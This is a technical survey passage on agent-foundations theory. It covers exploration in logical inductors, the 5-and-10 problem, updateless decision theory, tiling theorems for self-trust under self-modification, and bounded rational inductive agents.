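Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee, which applies the idea to all computable environments. Mentee is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's, which compares the agent with the best possible policy. However, the mentor can be far from optimal, as long as it is trustworthy about the dangers that matter. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both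 a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

A mentor who acts can also protect the agent from dangers that a mentor who only vetoes actions would miss. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some disastrous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise them as disastrous. An agent that copies only what it has seen the mentor do would avoid them too.

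### Letting simpler agents take the risks

An agent built on a logical inductor can also learn from the trials of simpler versions of itself, as a commenter on *Musings on Exploration* pointed out. According to the commenter, each simpler version has some chance of causing a disaster by exploring, but only a few will. A more powerful successor could then use their results to choose well without taking the risk itself.

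Appel answered that this might let an agent learn faster but would not make it explore less, because the standard rules require infinitely many exploration steps whatever the agent already knows. This objection applies only to those rules, since a designer could write one that stops exploration once simpler agents have supplied enough evidence. The larger difficulty is that every agent in the sequence is a simpler agent for those after it. If each one leaves exploration to its predecessors, trials end with the first agent to do so, and a wealthy trader can begin its bets the next day.

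The method also works better for mathematical questions than for physical ones. In the 5-and-10 problem, simulating a smaller agent that takes the ten shows exactly what would happen, and a simulated catastrophe does no harm. But a simulation of a vacuum collapse is only as accurate as the physics the agent puts into it. If the simpler agents have to run their trials in the real world, one fatal trial can end the sequence for all of them.

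### A crude rule may be worth keeping

Kosoy's remaining objection to Appel is that the policy that makes the best use of information is much harder to compute than simple exploration methods. Her example of a simple method is posterior sampling, the form of Thompson sampling that her own algorithm uses. For a finite set of hypotheses about finite environments, posterior sampling runs in polynomial time. She believes, though she isn't quite certain, that the best policy can't be computed that fast. A direct search has to consider every sequence of actions and results. With two actions and two possible results in each round, there are about a trillion sequences after 20 rounds.

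So a bounded agent may have to choose between a crude exploration rule and no exploration. Suppose 1,000 rounds remain in the 5-and-10 problem, there are no traps, and the agent thinks 10 has a 10% chance of being worth 1 per round and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. A successor that always takes 5 gets 0.5 per round, or 500 in total. A successor that tries 10 in the first round and acts on the result expects about 550. One that takes each action on 1% of rounds by rule, and otherwise does what looks best, expects about 540. The crude rule gets most of the possible gain, and it beats no exploration whenever the agent thinks 10 has more than about a 1.1% chance of being better.

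An agent that could not work out the best plan would therefore have good reason to build a successor with the 1% rule, as Demski expects. But once the successor has taken 10 and seen the result, it learns nothing more from the rule about a payoff that never changes. The successor would then expect to gain 0.005 a round by removing the rule, as Appel expects.

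## Can proofs of self-trust for expected-utility agents accommodate exploration?

An agent built on a logical inductor can have reasons to rewrite itself that no amount of exploration removes. Garrabrant gives an example that adds a hidden bit to his problem about being expected to take 5. Each day a fair coin sets a bit b to 0 or 1, and the agent sees b before it acts. A much more powerful predictor does not see b, but it knows how the agent would respond to either value, including when the agent would explore. The utility is

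U = (action + b × 100 × q) / 1000

where q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes 5 if b is 0.

When b is 0, the prediction has no effect on utility, so the agent does better by taking 10. When b is 1, the agent would like q to be high, but q depends on what it would do if b were 0, and today's action does not change that, so taking 10 is again better. The agent learns to take 10 every day and gets 0.010. If it took 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1, it would get 0.005 on half the days and 0.110 on the other half, an average of 0.0575. Before it sees b, the agent would therefore prefer a successor that follows this policy.

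### Deciding from the prior

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this reason to rewrite. The agent asks which action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. In the first version, UDT 1.0, the agent responds to an observation o with

π*(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | the agent takes a on observing o)

Here π* is the agent's policy and u is its utility. The expectation uses the agent's prior, its beliefs before it observed o. Under this prior, taking 5 whenever b is 0 loses 0.005 half the time and gains 0.1 the other half, so the agent does it.

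UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, which can go wrong when the responses have to match. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased after the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If its prior makes red likely for the other press, it presses red. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once.

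LessWrong's topic guide entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn", but UDT can still use evidence. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias and a predictor that pays $100 after tails to an agent that would have paid $10 after heads. The agent first sees some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should estimate the bias and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

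In the same way, UDT with a good prior can choose to try 10 once and keep taking it if the result is good, so it needs no forced trials. But a logical inductor does not start with a good prior, and policy selection, which makes decisions using the prices from some early day, is only a rough substitute for one.

### A theorem for agents that do not know what they will choose

Demski and colleagues sketch tiling theorems for both versions of UDT, assuming an ideal prior. In their formalism, a policy assigns one action to each possible observation, and observations include the agent's memories. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they fix the agent's response to other observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart would be pretending to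 use the iron.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 is easy to prove. For every self-modifying policy, there is another that produces the same behaviour without self-modification. If utility depends only on behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision it cannot foresee.

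UDT 1.0 does face that problem, and the paper's Theorem 3 covers it. Suppose that m is a self-modifying action available at observation o, and m̂ is its harmless double. E(a) stands for the expected utility given that the agent takes a at o. E(a, b) is the expected utility given that it also takes b at another observation, o′. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** m fixes the response to exactly one other observation, o′, as some ordinary action f.
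- **Fine-grained fairness.** E(m) = E(m̂, f). Rewriting yourself to take f is worth the same as pretending to do so and then taking f anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Let J be whichever action at o′ belongs to the best pair of actions. Then the highest value of E(a, J) is at least the highest value of E(a, b). So the agent expects as much from "whichever action is best" as it does from any action it can name.
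- **Action coordination.** Let K be whichever action at o′ has the highest expected utility by itself. The agent is certain that J and K are the same action.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will take K at o′.

With a ranging over the ordinary actions at o, the proof is a chain:

E(m) = E(m̂, f) ≤ maxₐ E(a, f) ≤ maxₐ,ᵦ E(a, b) ≤ maxₐ E(a, J) = maxₐ E(a, K) = maxₐ E(a)

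The first equality follows from fairness. The next two steps hold because a maximum is at least as large as any of the values it is taken over. Faith in joint argmax gives the last inequality, and action coordination replaces J with K. Knowledge of the decision procedure removes K, because supposing something already certain changes nothing. So some ordinary action is at least as good as m.

For example, suppose the agent can install the instruction "take 10 tomorrow". If it is sure that it will take whatever is best tomorrow, and expects that to be worth as much as 10, it gains nothing by installing the instruction. This holds even if it hasn't worked out that the best action is to take 10.

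Demski and colleagues consider the faith assumption too strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. The chain also contains expectations about expectations, which an ordinary probability distribution can't always handle without contradiction.

### The theorem with and without exploration

*Understanding Trust* does not discuss exploration, and all its policies are deterministic, so the consequences for exploration have to be inferred from the assumptions.

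Consider an agent that never explores and will face the 5-and-10 problem tomorrow, where 5 is worth 0.5 and 10 is worth 1. Suppose that nothing it does today affects this. It is certain to follow its rule, so the value it expects from following the rule is simply what it expects overall:

P(5) × 0.5 + P(10) × 1

Faith in joint argmax requires this to be at least 1, which is possible only if P(5) is zero. The expected utility given 5 is then zero divided by zero.

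An agent can satisfy the assumptions without knowing its choice, but only if all the actions it might take look equally good. A chess player may be undecided between two moves and still think either would be excellent if chosen, because they would choose it only after finding it best. Any action that looks worse must have probability zero. The theorem compares expected utilities for such actions, but probability theory alone does not define these expected utilities.

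Filling in the missing values by convention would allow the theorem to be true of an agent with a spurious counterfactual. Suppose the convention makes taking 10 worth 0, and the agent is certain that it will take 5. By fairness, installing the instruction "take 10 tomorrow" is also worth 0, so the agent does not want to install it. The chain of inequalities holds, and the agent trusts its successors to take 5 forever. The theorem rules out only a wish to change, and this agent has no such wish because it is wrong about the value of 10.

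Now let the agent explore with probability 0.01, choosing either action at random when it does. It takes 5 with probability 0.005, so every expectation is defined. The faith assumption holds too, because the agent correctly expects 1 if it takes the better action. But knowledge of the decision procedure is now false, since the agent takes the better action with a probability of only 0.995. The last step of the chain fails:

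E(a, K) = 1, but E(a) = 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.9975

The instruction "take 10 tomorrow" is worth 1, because it overrides exploration. The agent prefers it by 0.0025, which is the small loss from exploring. Exploration caused the same sort of loss in Eisenstat's theorem for logical inductors.

Including the exploration signal in the observation narrows the failure but doesn't remove it. The policy could then be "if the signal is on, take 5; otherwise take the best action". When the signal is off, the agent follows its usual rule, so the theorem can still apply to that part of the policy. When the signal is on, the agent knowingly takes the worse action, so it would rewrite that part.

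Exploration can also violate the fairness assumption. Demski and colleagues argue that every tiling theorem needs some assumption of this kind, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for tiling. Such an assumption would exclude the troll who blows up the bridge when the agent explores.

But fairness can fail even if nobody punishes exploration. In Garrabrant's problem without the hidden bit, taking 5 is worth about 0.006 as an unexpected trial but about 0.105 as a fixed instruction. Fine-grained fairness requires these two values to be equal.

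The theorem also covers only changes to a single response, whereas removing an exploration rule changes the response to every future observation at which the agent would have explored. Demski and colleagues expect some limit of this kind to remain in more realistic theorems, because a learning agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change by any finite time, and so can't find out how good the change is. They don't mention exploration here, but the argument applies to it. An agent can compare one day with and without a trial, but it can't observe the full results of giving up trials for good.

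### Why a logical inductor does not fit the theorem yet

Demski and colleagues want to replace the ideal prior with a logical inductor, whose self-trust theorems could support the expectations about expectations. Demski tried this with Martín Soto, but their version of UDT was not very good, and the attempt produced no tiling theorem.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as an observation. An inductor's beliefs change as it computes, even without new input, so a policy would have to map its entire belief state to an action. But a sentence listing every price on day n is far longer than any sentence the inductor prices that day, and the logical induction criterion places almost no constraint on the prices of sentences this large.

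In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed choosing those prices so that each day's change in belief becomes an ordinary Bayesian update, as though the agent had observed its new prices. His conditions still allow odd solutions, including one in which the agent is certain every day that its prices will stay the same, and the next day they change. Soto suggested also requiring an agent that believes a general statement to believe its instances, however long they are. Demski and colleagues conjecture that conditions like these would be enough for a tiling theorem.

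Exploration seems unlikely to provide the missing beliefs. Each day's list of prices is longer than the previous day's, so the agent is never in the same state of belief twice. It can't learn how to respond to a state by trying different actions in that state, and would have to generalise from other states.

### Agents that test promises

The bounded rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, who choose by auction between hypotheses that promise rewards, avoid conditional expectations altogether. In each round the agent also estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. It must meet two conditions:

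- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have followed its recommendation in a set of test rounds. The running total of rewards minus promises over those tests must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting the hypothesis.

In the 5-and-10 problem, one hypothesis recommends taking the 10 and promises a reward of 1. Every test yields that reward, so the hypothesis's total never falls below zero and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always at least 1. Since the agent's estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, it must take the 10 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

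The theory assigns no reward to options the agent does not take. Oesterheld and colleagues show why this matters with a choice between two options. One pays ½, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would know its own choice and would then prefer the option it hadn't chosen, which is a contradiction. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take the certain ½ almost always.

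A similar case explains why Oesterheld and colleagues do not want to require randomisation. Much of the literature on repeated choice judges an agent by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned from the best fixed option, and agents can keep regret low by randomising. In a version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes the first option. That option pays ¼ + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second has no regret but earns 0.25, the lowest possible reward.

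Testing promises replaces forced exploration here, but it does not yet provide a theory of self-trust. These agents care only about the current round's reward, so they place no value on a successor's later rewards.

They also can't test a successor exactly like themselves. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses it considers, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, which breaks the second condition. The agent must therefore be slightly slower to compute than the hypotheses, so they can't include a copy of it.

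### A commitment to try every pair

*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026) combines these agents with Theorem 3 and makes exploration part of the argument. It names no author, but it appears on the personal site of a mathematics doctoral student called Ed, who lists among his projects a study of attempts to remove deception from a language model. That study is *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025), so Eduard Kapelko probably wrote both. Some steps in *Tiling Without Omniscience* do not hold as written, so it is best read as a proposal.

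It starts by allowing the faith assumption to fail by ε. The other steps of the chain do not magnify this error, so any preference the agent has for a modification is at most ε. The aim is then to show that the errors shrink as the agent learns.

To do this, the document treats each pair of actions, one at o and one at o′, as a single option with a fixed average reward. If there are three actions at each observation, the agent has a table of nine rewards to learn. Without exploration, the main theorem also needs an assumption called branch independence, that the agent's action at o carries no information about its action at o′. The document gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise:

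| | With the first action at o′ | With the second action at o′ |
|---|---|---|
| Action A at o | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Action B at o | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B in both columns. But if the agent takes the second action at o′ whenever it takes A and the first whenever it takes B, A yields 0.2 and B yields 0.8.

The document's alternative is for the agent to commit to trying every pair infinitely often, while the fraction of rounds on which it explores tends to zero. Requiring the agent to try pairs is stronger than requiring Garrabrant's density-zero exploration, under which it might never take two unusual actions in a row.

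Fairness implies that no self-modification can be worth more than the best pair in the table. An agent that has tried every pair will eventually get the best reward on nearly every round. So the true gain from modifying itself, averaged over all rounds, tends to zero.

### Do the agent's estimates converge as well?

The agent acts on estimates, so the theorem also needs the estimated gain to vanish on average. The proof relies on what the agent learns in rounds when it tries a pair, but the conclusion is an average over all rounds. Suppose the agent tries some pair only on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which amounts to a thousand trials in the first million rounds. Its estimate could be right on those thousand rounds and wrong by 0.5 on the other 999,000. The average error would then be 0 over the trials but almost 0.5 over all rounds.

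A logical inductor could behave like this because the document requires the exploration schedule to be quick to compute. The inductor can therefore predict when exploration will happen, which lets a wealthy trader distort the prices on every round without exploration.

A second gap is that the market's estimate for the modification m itself may stay wrong. The document presents it as an advantage that the commitment never requires an irreversible self-modification, because the agent tries only the harmless double m̂ followed by f. Fairness makes the true value of m equal to that of this pair, but the market's estimates for the two can still differ. If the agent never performs m, bets about what follows from m lapse, so nothing corrects a wrong estimate.

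The agent's confidence in its own rule raises a similar problem. One error term is the probability the agent assigns, given each action, to that action not being the best one. To show that this term vanishes, the document assumes that the agent takes an action only if that action has the highest estimated utility. An agent committed to exploring breaks this assumption. If it normally takes 10, then given that it takes 5, it is almost certainly exploring, so the error probability for 5 stays close to 1 however rare exploration becomes. The supporting lemma also requires the probability of the action being conditioned on to stay positive in the limit, but the probability of taking 5 tends to zero.

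These gaps look repairable in a simple enough setting:

- The agent could use the average reward from past trials of each pair as its estimate on every round. With fixed average rewards, these estimates would settle down.
- It could value m by definition as the pair m̂ and f, which would build fairness into the agent.
- The proof needs the last error term only for the action with the highest value. The agent usually takes that action, so the error there can vanish.

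The result would then apply to an agent that learns a fixed table of rewards by averaging. This agent would no longer need a logical inductor's conditional expectations, so the theorem would have little bearing on agents that rely on them. Fixed rewards also exclude traps, since after a fatal action later trials could not yield the same rewards as before.

Even with these repairs, the theorem would assume that the agent explores. The document doesn't address whether the agent would want to keep its commitment to explore. As in *Understanding Trust*, each modification changes one response, so the agent has no option to cancel the whole commitment. On a round when the agent is due to try a bad pair, it would still gain by overriding the trial, and the average gain vanishes only because such rounds become rare.

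*Tiling Without Omniscience* acknowledges other limits. An agent that makes a single decision cannot use the exploration argument, because it has no later rounds in which to benefit from trials. The proof also assumes that the agent and its successor share one inductor. If the successor had its own, there would be two sets of prices, and the agent would need a way to evaluate decisions based on the successor's prices.

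### Trust between two inductors

According to *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, Demski has given lower priority to perfecting decision theory and now studies agents that update on evidence in the usual way. He is trying to work out when one logical inductor should trust another, where the first represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the second represents the progress of AI.

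Demski and Anson Berns worked on this in 2026 by adapting an existing criterion for when one reasoner should defer to another. AI models wrote most of the proofs and checked them with the proof checker Lean. Demski cautions that these checks can't show whether the mathematics models reality well.

He also lists the model's limitations. Its agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the model ignores updatelessness, so it does not address the reason for rewriting in the hidden-bit problem. It also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, which are beliefs that help to make themselves true. It covers only outer alignment, giving an AI the right objective, and not whether the AI would come to pursue that objective.
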